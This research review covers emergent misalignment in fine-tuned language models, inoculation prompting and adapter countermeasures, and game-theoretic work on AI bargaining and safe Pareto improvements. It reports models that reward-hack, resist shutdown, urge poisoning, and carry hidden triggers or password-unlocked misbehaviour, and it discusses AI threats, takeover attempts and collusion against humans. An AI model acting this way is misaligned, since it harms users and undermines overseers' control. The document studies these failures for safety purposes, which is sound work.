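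The code alone did not cause the change. When the researchers altered the data so that users asked for insecure code for a computer security class, the same kind of training did not make the models broadly misaligned on the standard questions. This fits the persona account, because secretly sabotaging a user implies something bad about the assistant and helping a teacher does not. In another version, models trained to write insecure code only after a trigger phrase were broadly misaligned only when the phrase was present.

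Mia Taylor, then at the Center, and colleagues tested whether much milder faults would spread too. In *School of Reward Hacks* (2025), they studied reward hacking, which is exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing it properly. They built more than a thousand examples of it on harmless tasks, such as writing poems and simple computer functions, and fine-tuned four models on them. The models went on to exploit other scoring systems and preferred graders who knew less. GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model, also fantasised about establishing a dictatorship, encouraged users to poison their husbands and tried to avoid being shut down. The team calls its evidence preliminary and wants tests with more realistic tasks and training methods.

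A case study published by the Center in 2025 used training data without even examples of cheating. Its author fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to express unpopular tastes in music, architecture and atmosphere. The model then gave misaligned answers to the original study's questions 15.9% of the time on average. Further tests indicated that the unpopularity of the tastes was the cause. Nothing in the training examples was obviously harmful, so developers cannot rely on removing harmful examples from their data to prevent misalignment.

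### Inoculation prompting

Daniel Tan of the Center on Long-Term Risk and colleagues proposed a countermeasure in *Inoculation Prompting* (2025). It applies when the training data teach something useful and something unwanted together:

1. The developer writes a short instruction that asks for the unwanted behaviour, such as "You are a malicious, evil assistant".
2. The developer puts this instruction in front of every training example and trains the model as usual.
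3. The developer removes the instruction before anyone uses the model.

Training changes a model most on examples it was unlikely to produce. A helpful assistant is unlikely to give a malicious answer, so training on such answers without the instruction pushes the model towards being malicious in general. If the model is instructed to be malicious, such an answer is much more likely, so there is less pressure to change the model's character. The method resembles vaccination only loosely, since the model does not build up resistance.

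Tan and colleagues demonstrated this with training examples written entirely in Spanish and in capital letters. When they trained a model with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", it learned to write in capitals but kept answering in English. They report that the method also reduced emergent misalignment, defended against hidden triggers planted in the data, and limited the spread of traits through data that seem unrelated to those traits.

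Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that inoculation prompting removed 75–90% of the emergent misalignment caused by reward hacking in the company's production reinforcement learning, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). This is the strongest evidence in this field that a method works under a company's actual training conditions, but it concerns general misalignment rather than spite or sadism in particular.

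### Hidden misalignment

A model that behaves well in tests may still be misaligned when something reminds it of its training. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied this by comparing answers to ordinary questions with answers to the same questions after they had added such a cue. Mixing in benign data did not remove the misalignment, and neither did further training on benign data:

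| Attempted fix | Model | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers with a cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making insecure code only 20% of the data | GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% |
| Training on 10,000 benign examples afterwards | GPT-4o | near zero | 0.41% |
| Having users ask for insecure code for teaching | GPT-4.1 | near zero | 7.1% |

In the top two rows, the cue was an instruction to format the answer as Python code. In the bottom row, it was a request that mentioned preparing materials for a class. Diluting the bad data therefore hid the problem without removing it. The later benign training nearly removed it, since the rate with the cue was only 0.41%, though that is still about ten times the rate without the cue. The third result corrects the earlier finding that an educational purpose prevents emergent misalignment, though the effect was only 0.3% in GPT-4o.

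Ordinary cues could reveal misalignment just as well. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, of which the 20% containing fish were poisonous. The fine-tuned model gave no misaligned answers when asked how to make a quick buck, but 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when the question was how to make a quick buck in the maritime industry.

Inoculation prompting had the same weakness. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the "malicious, evil assistant" instruction, then tested it with other instructions. Even harmless instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI", led to misaligned answers. They did not have this effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

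A second experiment used data that had led GPT-4.1 to adopt the persona of Adolf Hitler. When asked its name in a particular format, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. The researchers then inoculated ten copies with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". When tested without this instruction, seven of them named Hitler in at most 1% of their answers. With it, the nine copies in which inoculation had worked named him almost every time. Even an instruction never to adopt unexpected characters sometimes had this effect. Another inoculation prompt worked much better, and the persona returned only when the test instruction closely resembled it. Dubiński and colleagues did not find a reliable way to predict which wording would work.

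These tests differ from Anthropic's training, in which the model learns from its own answers and writes out its reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues tried to come closer by training GPT-4.1 on false trivia answers that it had produced itself under an inoculation prompt. When they used that prompt again, 11.6% of its answers to the standard questions were misaligned, compared with 21.6% for a model trained on another model's false answers. Harmless and opposite prompts no longer caused misalignment. The same approach helped DeepSeek-V3.1 but not Qwen3-32B. Including written reasoning in the training data also reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. According to Dubiński and colleagues, Anthropic's researchers had found that ordinary safety training after reward hacking could leave a model with misalignment that appeared only in certain contexts.

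Inoculation can also weaken traits that developers want. If every example carries the same instruction, the good behaviour may come to depend on it too. Two of the Center's researchers, Maxime Riché and Niels Warncke, found that rewording the instruction from example to example restored the good behaviour but also brought back some of the bad. The method also needs a model that will do what the instruction asks, so a model that refuses to write hate speech cannot easily be inoculated against it. In reinforcement learning, asking for bad behaviour can lead the model to try more of it.

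### Two newer versions

*Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, 2026) describes work funded by the Center on *stratified inoculation prompting*, in which a small group of training examples does not carry the inoculation prompt. The developer chooses examples that show the good behaviour without the bad one and pairs them with varied ordinary prompts, including some that explicitly reject the bad behaviour. All the other examples carry the inoculation prompt. The developer repeats the clean examples so that 5% of the data makes up a quarter of the training. This directly trains the model to keep the good behaviour when nobody asks for the bad one.

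They tested the new method on six combinations of model and trait. In one, a model had to learn to give historical context without learning to give dangerous advice about extreme sports. Compared with ordinary inoculation, the method reduced unwanted behaviour under unrelated prompts in all six cases and kept more of the good behaviour on average. It also produced less emergent misalignment in all three cases that involved harmful advice. Across all the prompts, though, the bad behaviour remained more common than in models trained entirely on clean data.

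A developer who uses this method has to be careful about which examples count as clean, because letting bad ones into the clean group substantially increased the unwanted behaviour. Treating clean examples as bad did little damage. The researchers knew in advance which examples were clean and introduced labelling mistakes at random. A real developer would have to sort the data with a classifier, which might keep missing the same subtle kind of malice.

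The bad behaviour also stays available to anyone who asks for it. Dymkiewicz and colleagues reduced this problem by teaching the model to misbehave only when the prompt contains a password, which a company could remove from users' messages. This could protect against ordinary misuse, but it is an odd choice for reducing s-risks, since someone who stole both the model and the password could still make it act maliciously. The researchers also did not search systematically for other prompts that might unlock the behaviour.

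Riché and colleagues replace the instruction with a small, separate set of weights called an *adapter*, which adjusts how the model behaves. The developer first trains one adapter only on examples of the unwanted trait. With that adapter attached to the model and frozen, the developer trains a second one on the mixed data. Because the first adapter already supplies the unwanted trait, training puts less pressure on the second to learn it. The developer then discards the first adapter and keeps the second.

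The adapter method can deal with behaviour that no instruction brings out. In one test, Riché and colleagues trained a model on French text written in a cipher it did not know, aiming to teach it the French but not the cipher. Ordinary inoculation failed because the model could not write the cipher on request, but the adapter method worked. In three tests for hidden triggers, the team found many after ordinary inoculation and none after the simplest version of the adapter method. An automated search for prompts that provoke harmful behaviour also found no new ones, though the team calls this weak evidence.

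The simplest version also lost more of the good behaviour than ordinary inoculation did. Two complex versions kept more of it but allowed more hidden triggers. Across all nine experiments, the adapters gave the best combinations of suppressing bad traits and keeping good ones, but the results were so uncertain that Riché and colleagues do not claim to know how large the advantage is.

One of the methods Riché and colleagues used for comparison came from a paper by Anthropic's fellowship programme. PC Gamer's *Deliberately giving AI a dose of evil may make it less evil* reported that the paper proposed making a model's persona more evil during training so that it would be less evil afterwards. The researchers add a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, rather than using an instruction or an adapter, and remove it once training is over. In the comparison, this did about as well overall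 as inoculation prompting, and it worked on two of the three traits that instructions could not bring out.

### Does this carry over to powerful AI?

The experiments above mostly test chat models that researchers deliberately trained on bad data, and score them on a few dozen questions. A misaligned answer may be a bigoted remark, dangerous advice or a wish for AI to rule the world, so the scores do not show how much of the effect is spite or sadism, the traits that matter most for s-risks. A model that talks like a villain in a conversation also may not have a lasting desire to hurt anyone.

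The persona account may also fit future systems less well. Warncke notes that it describes training on instructions better than it describes reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a computer can check, a method companies use on their leading models. The more an AI's behaviour comes from trial and error, the less we may learn from its resemblance to characters in human text. A very capable AI might also punish or threaten others because it had worked out that doing so would serve its goals, whatever persona its developers had given it.

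Macé and colleagues ask the more basic question of whether developers can shape the goals of an AI that they have failed to align. An AI might first pick up rough motives, such as harming rivals in certain situations, that later settle into a stable goal. Reducing spite would then work only if developers could predict both which motives their training produces and what goal those motives turn into. Alternatively, the final goal might depend only on what the training rewards and on what kinds of solution neural networks tend to find. In that case a less competitive training objective might help, but not if neural networks tend to become AIs that hide their real goals during training. Macé and colleagues are not confident that reducing spite in a misaligned AI is possible, but they know of no finding that rules it out.

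Warncke works on personas anyway because nobody has access to the future systems in question, and no single path to catastrophe stands out. He therefore wants research that would be useful in many scenarios. This is a sensible way to choose a research topic under uncertainty, but it does not show that the methods will work on a superhuman AI.

### Would others do this work anyway?

Companies do not want their assistants to recommend poisoning people, and methods that prevent it are useful to every branch of AI safety. Nevan Wichers and colleagues independently introduced inoculation prompting in 2025, the same year as Tan's team, so the idea would probably have reached AI companies without the Center. Follow-up work by OpenAI and Anthropic on emergent misalignment shows that the Center's research had influence, but it also suggests that large laboratories will now study the problem whether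 or not a small charity does.

Other parts of the programme seem less likely to appeal to developers. A company that wants to avoid harmful answers has little reason to distinguish an AI that would kill people from one that would torture them, or to check whether an AI punishes to deter or for pleasure. It may also have a commercial reason to train AIs against one another, since competition can teach useful skills. Macé and colleagues think some measures against spite would be easy enough for developers to accept. But before asking a company to stop choosing models by relative performance, the Center would need evidence that this makes the models spiteful, and it has not published the experiments that could provide that evidence.

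## Why AI systems might fight or carry out threats

An AI that feels no malice might still cause suffering on purpose if doing so helped it win a dispute. It might also fight another AI over resources when both would have gained more by sharing them.

### How suffering becomes a bargaining tool

If an AI or a person cares about the suffering of others, a threatener can make that suffering the penalty for refusing a demand. The threatener need not care about the suffering, and the victims need not be involved in the dispute. Such threats would not work on an agent indifferent to suffering, so moral concern makes an agent easier to pressure. This is one reason Yudkowsky wants to leave descriptions of the worst outcomes out of an AI's goals.

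If the target of a threat gives in, nobody has to suffer. The danger is that the target refuses and the threatener carries out the threat. By then the threat has failed to win the concession, and carrying it out would only leave the threatener worse off, so the target may expect the threatener to back down. To be believed, the threatener needs a credible commitment, meaning a binding promise or threat that others have good reason to think it will carry out. A reputation it wants to protect in later disputes may also be enough.

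Threats can benefit the threatener even when they usually fail. Suppose a successful threat gains the threatener 10 units and carrying out a failed one loses it 1. If the target gives in 20% of the time, the threatener gains 1.2 units on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1), although it has to carry out the threat four times in five. With these figures, threatening is worthwhile whenever the chance of success is above one in eleven. A target that never gives in removes the incentive, but only if the threatener learns this before committing to the threat.

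The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 research agenda, *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence*, is about preventing such threats and other conflicts between powerful AI systems. The Center suspected that threats against altruistic values might be among the largest sources of expected suffering. The agenda draws on game theory, international relations, behavioural economics and machine learning. Its questions include how AI systems could make their commitments credible, which ways of bargaining avoid destruction, and how human overseers would affect the result. The Center says the agenda still influences its priorities.

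### Why rational parties fight

Much of this work starts from a puzzle about war. Fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared, so both would do better to reach the same result by agreement. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked what stops rational leaders from doing so.

Suppose two sides dispute a stake worth 100. Each has a 50% chance of winning all of it in a war, and each loses 10 by fighting, so each can expect 40 from war. Both sides would do better with any split that gives each of them more than 40, and a side that gets exactly 40 is indifferent between the split and war.

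Fearon states this in general terms. Suppose the stake is worth 1, side A would win a war with probability *p*, and the two sides' costs of war are *c*ᴀ and *c*ʙ. A expects *p* − *c*ᴀ from war and B expects 1 − *p* − *c*ʙ, so both prefer to war any settlement that gives A a share between *p* − *c*ᴀ and *p* + *c*ʙ. This range is as wide as the two costs combined, so more destructive wars leave more room for a deal. The result assumes that the sides can divide the stake as finely as they like and that neither is risk-seeking.

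A deal may still fail because each side knows things that the other does not. If the stake is worth 100 and war would cost each side 10, a side that thinks it has a 70% chance of winning expects 60 from war. If the other side thinks its own chance is 60%, it expects 50. Together they demand at least 110, so no deal would satisfy both. A deal is possible as long as the two estimates add up to no more than 120%.

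The two estimates cannot both be right, and Fearon holds that rational agents with the same information should reach the same estimate. The two sides could therefore resolve the disagreement by sharing what they know. But a weak side gains by sounding strong, and a strong side may hide its plans so that its enemy cannot prepare. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff gave his side an even chance if it attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence, but the Russians had no reason to believe what it said about its forces. Mobilising troops is more convincing than talking, since a side that is bluffing may not dare to do it, but mobilising also makes war more likely.

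Wars can also start when both sides agree about their chances of winning. Suppose A and B each have an even chance of winning a prize worth 100, and A can make one final demand before they fight. War would do 10 worth of damage to A, and A thinks it equally likely that B would suffer 10 or 40. B will settle for 40 in the first case and for 10 in the second. If A demands 60, B accepts either way. If A demands 90, there is an even chance that B accepts and an even chance of a war worth 40 to A, so A gets 65 on average. A rational A that cares only about its average gain demands 90 and accepts the risk of war.

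### Promises that nobody can enforce

Two sides may both prefer a deal to war and still reject it because one of them would later break it. Suppose A and B dispute territory worth 100, with most of its benefits in the future, and war costs B 10. A's chance of winning will rise from 50% now to 90% next year, so B's expected gain from fighting will fall from 40 to 0. A would gladly promise B a permanent share worth 45, but next year A could take almost everything, and B would gain nothing by fighting back. Unless A can bind itself to the deal, B does better to attack now.

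The political scientist Robert Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, finds the same mechanism in two other kinds of war. In one, whoever strikes first gains an advantage. In the other, the disputed territory makes its owner stronger, so giving up some of it now invites larger demands later. In all three kinds of war, large and rapid shifts in power can lead to fighting. AI systems may be especially prone to this problem if their capabilities grow quickly and unevenly.

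Powell also argues that better information does not always bring peace. Civil wars often continue for years after the fighters have learned each other's strength. In the late 1930s Britain became less willing to accommodate Hitler as it grew more certain of what he wanted. Similarly, an AI that could read its rival's plans perfectly might discover that it had good reason to attack.

Fearon's third cause is a stake that the sides cannot divide, such as a throne. He finds it less convincing than the other two because the sides can usually add payments, take turns or draw lots. Mafia bosses, for instance, have apparently used lotteries to allocate construction contracts among families. Powell goes further and treats indivisible stakes as a commitment problem. In the example above, both sides prefer a coin toss for the whole stake, which is worth 50 to each, to war, which is worth only 40. But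 the loser of the toss may then refuse to hand over the stake.

### Readable code and conditional commitments

Software could remove some of these obstacles. Unlike a human leader, an AI could let a rival, or an inspector they both trust, examine its code to check how strong it is and what it will do, and it could change itself so that it would keep a promise even when breaking it would benefit it.

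These abilities depend on others understanding what they inspect. Today's AI systems consist largely of billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably predict from these numbers how a system will behave in a new situation. *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* applies the bargaining model of war to conflict between humans and AI with broadly human capabilities. It argues that we should expect dangerous misjudgements because AI systems are hard to interpret and their capabilities are hard to measure. Two AI systems might understand each other better than humans understand either, but this is a guess.

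The ability to make binding commitments also makes threats more credible. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how two AI systems might use this ability. Before they bargain, each can bind itself to a procedure for deciding what to demand and what to do if talks fail, and this procedure can respond to the other side's. In the paper's example, an AI called Alice demands everything if she can prove that the other AI, Bob, would eventually accept. Otherwise she insists on at least 50% and fights if they disagree. If Bob has bound himself to take no less than 70%, they fight.

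DiGiovanni assumes that every commitment is fully credible and that neither side has private information in Fearon's sense. Deals can still fail in his model because the two sides may make incompatible commitments. He doesn't assume that the agents will reach a Nash equilibrium, in which each one's strategy is a best reply to the other's. Each has to commit without being sure what the other will do, and may guess wrong. The model leaves out reputation and disputes among more than two parties.

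### Commitment races

An AI that can commit itself to a course of action has a reason to do so before its rival does. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that agents who choose actions entirely by their expected consequences can get caught in a race to commit as early as possible. Such agents give in whenever doing so has the best consequences, even if a rival created the situation by acting badly, and this rewards whoever committed first.

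The stake is again 100, but each side now loses 20 if they fight, so war is worth 30 to each. Each system can lock in a demand for 60 or stay flexible. If one locks in and the other is flexible, the flexible one accepts 40, since that is better than fighting. Two flexible systems split the stake evenly. The table gives A's payoff first.

| | B locks in 60 | B stays flexible |
|---|---|---|
| **A locks in 60** | 30, 30 | 60, 40 |
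| **A stays flexible** | 40, 60 | 50, 50 |

If both systems lock in a demand for 60, they demand 120 in total and have to fight. Each gets 30, when it could have had 50. Locking in is still the better choice for a system that thinks its rival is less than 50% likely to do the same. If it puts the chance at 40%, for example, it expects 48 from locking in and 46 from staying flexible. If both systems reason this way, they both lock in and fight.

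Systems with accurate beliefs can still fight. If each system locks in half the time and both know it, each expects a payoff of 45 whether or not it locks in, so neither has a reason to change. But a quarter of the time both lock in, and they fight.

Conditional commitments can help. If two systems each adopt the rule "demand 60% of the stake, but accept 50% if the other has also locked in a demand", they split the stake equally. But this rule leads to war against a rival that never accepts less than 60%, and a rule that gives way to such a rival gives every rival a reason to hold out for 60%. The systems therefore face the same choice between holding firm and giving way when they set their rules as when they set their demands.

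AI systems may also try to remove a rival's advantage from committing first. DiGiovanni points out that a system could choose not to learn what its rival has committed to until it has made its own commitment, so the rival would gain nothing by rushing. But if both systems do this, each commits without knowing what the other has done, and their demands may clash.

### Disagreement about what is fair

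Two AI systems could both want a reasonable compromise and still clash because they disagree about what is reasonable. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) study this in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* with a game in which two players each choose B or S. If both choose B, the first player gets 4 and the second gets 1. If both choose S, each gets 2. If they choose differently, both get nothing. The players could also let a coin toss that both can see decide between B and S.

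| Outcome | Payoffs | Total | Smaller payoff | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both choose B | 4 and 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Both choose S | 2 and 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| They toss a coin | 3 and 1.5 on average | 4.5 | 1.5 | 4.5 |

Someone who wants the greatest total will favour B, and someone who wants the worse-off player to do as well as possible will favour S. The coin toss gives the highest product of the two payoffs, a standard associated with the mathematician John Nash. All three standards are impartial, because none depends on which player is which. If two companies train their systems separately, one to maximise the total and the other to help the worse-off player, the first system will choose B and the second S. Both then get nothing, although each would have done better if both had followed the same one of these two standards.

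Disagreement about fairness matters when the players' positions differ and impartiality still leaves several reasonable standards. If the players' positions were symmetric, with one outcome giving payoffs of 3 and 2 and the other 2 and 3, every impartial standard would recommend a coin toss. Impartiality can also rule out some demands, since no impartial standard would favour payoffs of 1 and 11 over payoffs of 15 and 10.

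Stastny and colleagues tested this with reinforcement learning agents in simple games. In one of their training methods, an agent learns a cooperative strategy that serves a chosen standard of welfare, and a second strategy for punishing partners who do not cooperate. The agent may then mistake a partner that follows a different standard for one that is not cooperating. In one game, the players earn the most in total by always collecting certain coins together, but one of them benefits more. Under a standard that includes equality, the other player can sometimes take a coin alone, but an agent trained to maximise the total may retaliate against this.

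Agents that kept to one standard of fairness often failed to cooperate in games of this type. Agents that could switch between several standards cooperated significantly more but were easier to exploit, because if an agent will accept any reasonable standard, each partner has a reason to insist on the one that suits it best. The experiments used small games and agents much simpler than today's systems, so they illustrate the problem without showing how common it would be. This difficulty is part of why the Center on Long-Term Risk values safe Pareto improvements, which do not require agents to agree on what is fair.

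### Would capable AI avoid conflict anyway?

Allan Dafoe, one of Stastny's co-authors, coined the name "super-cooperative AGI hypothesis" for the idea that sufficiently advanced AI will be extremely good at cooperating with other advanced AI. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. An AI able to wage a catastrophic war should also be able to see that the war is wasteful. It could negotiate faster than any diplomat, check a rival's promises and design binding agreements that humans never thought of. If the hypothesis is correct, work on preventing AI conflict is unnecessary because the systems will solve the problem themselves.

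The objection has some formal support. *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* summarises a 2024 paper by DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, whose central result is that agents transparent enough to one another each have an incentive to avoid catastrophic bargaining failure. If all of them adopt the paper's strategies, each gets at least as much as it would from the trade it likes least. However, the first powerful AI systems may not be able to read one another well enough for this result to apply.

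Jesse Clifton, Samuel Martin and Anthony DiGiovanni replied to the objection in the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 essay series *When does technical work to reduce AGI conflict make a difference?* They argue that advanced AI systems would fail to avoid conflict if they did not see conflict as a loss, perhaps because they were spiteful or enjoyed risk, or if they became able to fight before they became able to avoid fighting.

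AI systems that are gaining power at the same time might fight because a system that stops to adopt tools for cooperation could fall behind or expose itself to attack. Checking another system's code may also take more computing power than either side has. Even if systems could inspect each other perfectly and make binding promises, they could still end up in conflict by making incompatible commitments.

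Specialized work on conflict is worthwhile only if it also achieves something that ordinary alignment research does not. Clifton and colleagues think an AI that tries to do what its overseers want could still enter a conflict that the overseers would reject on reflection. For example, its developers might have locked in a design that leaves it unable to make or check commitments. If alignment fails, the measures against spite described earlier might still help, as might training an AI to be less willing to take risks.

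The reply refutes the claim that capable AI will always avoid conflict. As the table of locked-in demands shows, greater intelligence helps a system predict the outcome of each choice, but it isn't enough to determine which of two good agreements its rival has already committed to. An AI could also be good at science and warfare without having thought carefully about commitments, or its human developers could make an early commitment on its behalf.

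The reply is weaker on how likely such conflicts are. Clifton and colleagues concede that the real disagreement is about the probability and scale of different conflicts and about how well particular interventions work. They estimate none of these, and they say their essays give few concrete examples. The more damage a conflict would do, the more reason each side has to leave itself a way out, so capable systems may try hardest to avoid the worst conflicts. A conflict also need not involve much suffering. It might destroy machines and resources without hurting anyone, and only some conflicts would include threats against an agent that cares about suffering.

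Confident claims that the problem is easy have not held up well either. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* originally argued that a superintelligent AI could resist a rival's influence simply by making its own commitment before simulating the rival. In April 2025 its author added that this argument had a potentially fatal flaw, but still thought the proposed solution might keep a small overlap between two sides' demands from causing a disaster.

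The strongest argument for working on AI conflict therefore concerns the period when AI systems can do great damage but cannot yet inspect one another or make flexible commitments. A developer could reduce the risk during this period by not letting its systems lock in demands early. Clifton and colleagues recommend studying how aligned systems should bargain to avoid binding themselves to disastrous policies, and how training produces preferences such as spite. They also warn that teaching AI systems to cooperate better could help them collude against humans.

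## Bargaining methods that make AI conflict less costly

Rival AI systems may never agree on how much each should demand, so some researchers try to make conflict between them less destructive without changing those demands. Armies have occasionally done the same by each sending out one champion and accepting the result of the duel.

### Surrogate goals

Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in 2016, in unpublished work at the Center on Long-Term Risk. Tobias Baumann coined the name in a 2017 blog post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Yudkowsky independently suggested something similar, which was to make an AI dread a trivial event above everything else.

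Suppose an AI called A cares about simulated people. A rival, B, threatens to torture some of them unless A hands over resources worth 50 units. Torturing them would cost B 10 units, and A considers it as bad as losing 100. If A gives in 30% of the time, B gains 8 units on average (0.3 × 50 − 0.7 × 10) and A loses 85 (0.3 × 50 + 0.7 × 100). A could respond as follows:

1. A builds a successor that also objects to something harmless, such as B wasting computing power on the digits of pi, and puts it in charge of A's affairs.
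2. A lets B check that the successor really has this goal.
3. The successor gives in to the harmless threat as often as A would have given in to the original one, 30% of the time.
4. B compares the two threats. Wasting the computing power costs B only 8 units, so the harmless threat earns it 9.4 on average instead of 8, and B switches.
5. When the successor refuses, B calculates digits of pi and nobody suffers.

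A's average loss, measured by its original values, falls from 85 to 15. The remaining 15 is what B extorts, which a surrogate goal does not prevent.

The third step has to be about right. If the successor gave in only 20% of the time, the harmless threat would earn B 3.6 and B would go back to threatening torture. If it gave in more often than A would have, B would extort more than before. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, which the Center published in April 2026, DiGiovanni calls a policy that gets this right "concession-equivalent". B also takes a risk by relying on a threat that the successor may only pretend to mind. The target can compensate B by responding equally to a harmless threat that is somewhat easier for B to carry out, as in the example. DiGiovanni adds that an AI can commit to treating the two kinds of threat alike without changing its preferences broadly.

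### The general definition

Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer (2022) generalised the idea in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*. They imagine players who each send a representative to play a game for them. By default, each player tells its representative to play as well as it can. The players could instead agree to limit which strategies the representatives consider and to have them value the outcomes differently from the players themselves. If the agreement leaves every player at least as well off as the default would have, however the representatives play, it is a safe Pareto improvement (SPI).

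DiGiovanni's agenda gives a broader definition. Each agent has a program, which is a rule for what to do that may depend on the other agents' programs. Write *p* for the list of all the agents' programs, *P* for the set of lists under consideration, and *u*ᵢ for agent *i*'s payoff. An SPI is a transformation *f* of the programs such that, for every *p* in *P* and every agent *i*,

*u*ᵢ(*f*(*p*)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(*p*).

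The payoffs under *f*(*p*) weakly Pareto-dominate those under *p*. These payoffs measure how well outcomes satisfy the agents' original preferences, so a surrogate goal doesn't meet this condition merely by giving a successor a new goal to satisfy.

The improvement is "safe" because it holds for every *p*. In the earlier case, two systems each either lock in a demand for 60 out of 100 or stay flexible, and a war is worth 30 to each. A rule that always splits the stake evenly would help them if both had locked in. But a system whose rival would have yielded would get 50 instead of 60, so the rule is not an SPI. A rule that changes only the war, making it worth 40 to each, is an SPI. Both systems can accept it without agreeing on who would have won the bargaining.

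In *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026) construct a safe Pareto improvement for the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each can dare or swerve. Here the second driver can also concede, which gives the first driver 8 and the second 0. The second driver would never choose this, because swerving always gives a higher payoff. Before playing, the drivers agree to write "dare" or "swerve" on paper, reveal their answers together and then act by a fixed rule. For example, if the first writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second concedes and the first transfers 3 of the 8 to the second. If both write "dare", they draw lots between crashing and both swerving.

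| What the drivers choose | Payoffs in ordinary play | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9 and −9 | −2 and −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5 and 1 | 5 and 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1 and 5 | 3 and 5 |
| Both swerve | 3 and 3 | 4 and 4 |

Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so both drivers still rank the outcomes in the same order, and the gaps between payoffs keep the same proportions. Neither driver therefore has a reason to choose differently on paper than on the road. A driver can sign whether they are sure the other will swerve or expect a crash.

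This construction does not work for every game. Without the option to concede, the outcomes worth 5 and 1 are already efficient, meaning nobody can gain unless someone else loses, so the agreement must leave payoffs of 5 and 1 unchanged. A rule that multiplies payoffs by one number and adds another can do this only if it leaves every payoff unchanged, so the crash stays as bad as before. Sauerberg and Oesterheld prove that a two-player game with two different efficient outcomes like these has no such SPI, even if the players can commit to destroying some of their own winnings.

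They also study payments between players and bets with outsiders on the game's outcome. The bets make SPIs available in almost any game where the players' interests are not wholly opposed. In tests on randomly generated games, payments in particular made SPIs much more frequent and more valuable. The players in those tests were abstract and had a common currency, which two AI systems fighting over control of a country might not have.

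### Renegotiation

The other main kind of SPI keeps each side's strategy and adds a fallback. DiGiovanni's example has two AIs bargaining over the values of a superintelligent successor. A demands a 50% share of those values. B demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if A refuses. Each can wrap its strategy in a renegotiation program, which works like this:

1. The program checks whether the other side also uses a renegotiation program. If not, it follows its original strategy.
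2. If so, it works out what the two original strategies would lead to, which here is the doomsday device.
3. When that outcome is wasteful, it proposes something better for both, such as each side attempting a takeover without doomsday devices.
4. If the two proposals match, both sides carry them out. Otherwise they go back to their original strategies.

A still demands 50% and B still demands 80%. They may still fight, but not with the worst weapon. A milder fallback is a simulated war whose result both sides promise to honour. Like a coin toss for the stake, it spares both sides the cost of fighting, and the loser cannot back out if the systems have bound themselves to the result. This kind of SPI requires both sides to adopt it, whereas a target can adopt a surrogate goal on its own, and the threatener then decides whether to direct threats at that goal.

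### When a softer fallback invites tougher demands

Agents that know a clash will be mild may take more risks, much as insured people may be less careful. Suppose two systems clash 20% of the time and each loses 100 units per clash, for an expected loss of 20 each. A fallback that reduces the loss per clash to 50 cuts the expected loss to 10. But if the milder outcome leads both systems to demand more and they clash 40% of the time, the expected loss returns to 20, and at higher clash rates the fallback leaves them worse off.

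The Chicken agreement avoids this by improving all the outcomes in proportion. A fallback that makes only the crash less harmful changes the game by making daring less dangerous. Its safety therefore depends on how each side chooses the strategy it puts inside its renegotiation program. DiGiovanni proposes two candidate conditions for this.

*Participation independence* means that an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side joins the SPI. A system that demands 50% from rivals without a fallback and 60% from rivals with one violates this condition, and its rivals would do better not to join. If it demands the same share from everyone, joining cannot weaken a rival's position.

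*Foreknowledge independence* is stricter. When the other side does not join, the agent must make the same demands it would have made had it known this in advance. Suppose a system expects most rivals to have a fallback and so asks everyone for 60%, but would have asked a particular rival for 50% had it known that rival would not join. It satisfies participation independence but violates foreknowledge independence. This matters most to outsiders. In the example above, if the higher demands also raise the rate of clashes with a rival that has no fallback to 40%, each clash still causes a loss of 100, so the expected loss is 40, twice what it was without SPIs.

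DiGiovanni finds the argument for participation independence simple and the argument for foreknowledge independence less clear, though some researchers consider this stricter condition important. Foreknowledge independence is also harder for a developer to meet, since it would cover every earlier decision about how the AI bargains, including decisions about its training. DiGiovanni describes his formal versions of both conditions as provisional.

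### Which improvement, and who would agree to it?

A dispute usually has many possible safe Pareto improvements (SPIs), and each side will prefer a different one. If both insist on their favourite, they face the original bargaining problem again. Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the SPI selection problem.

*Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) offers a partial solution and illustrates it with two AI assistants arranging a meeting between their employers. Slot 1 is worth 3 to the first assistant's employer and 1 to the second's, slot 2 is worth 1 and 3, and slot 3 is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, the meeting doesn't happen and both employers get 0. Each assistant may have good reason to insist on its employer's favourite slot, because it thinks the other is likely to yield.

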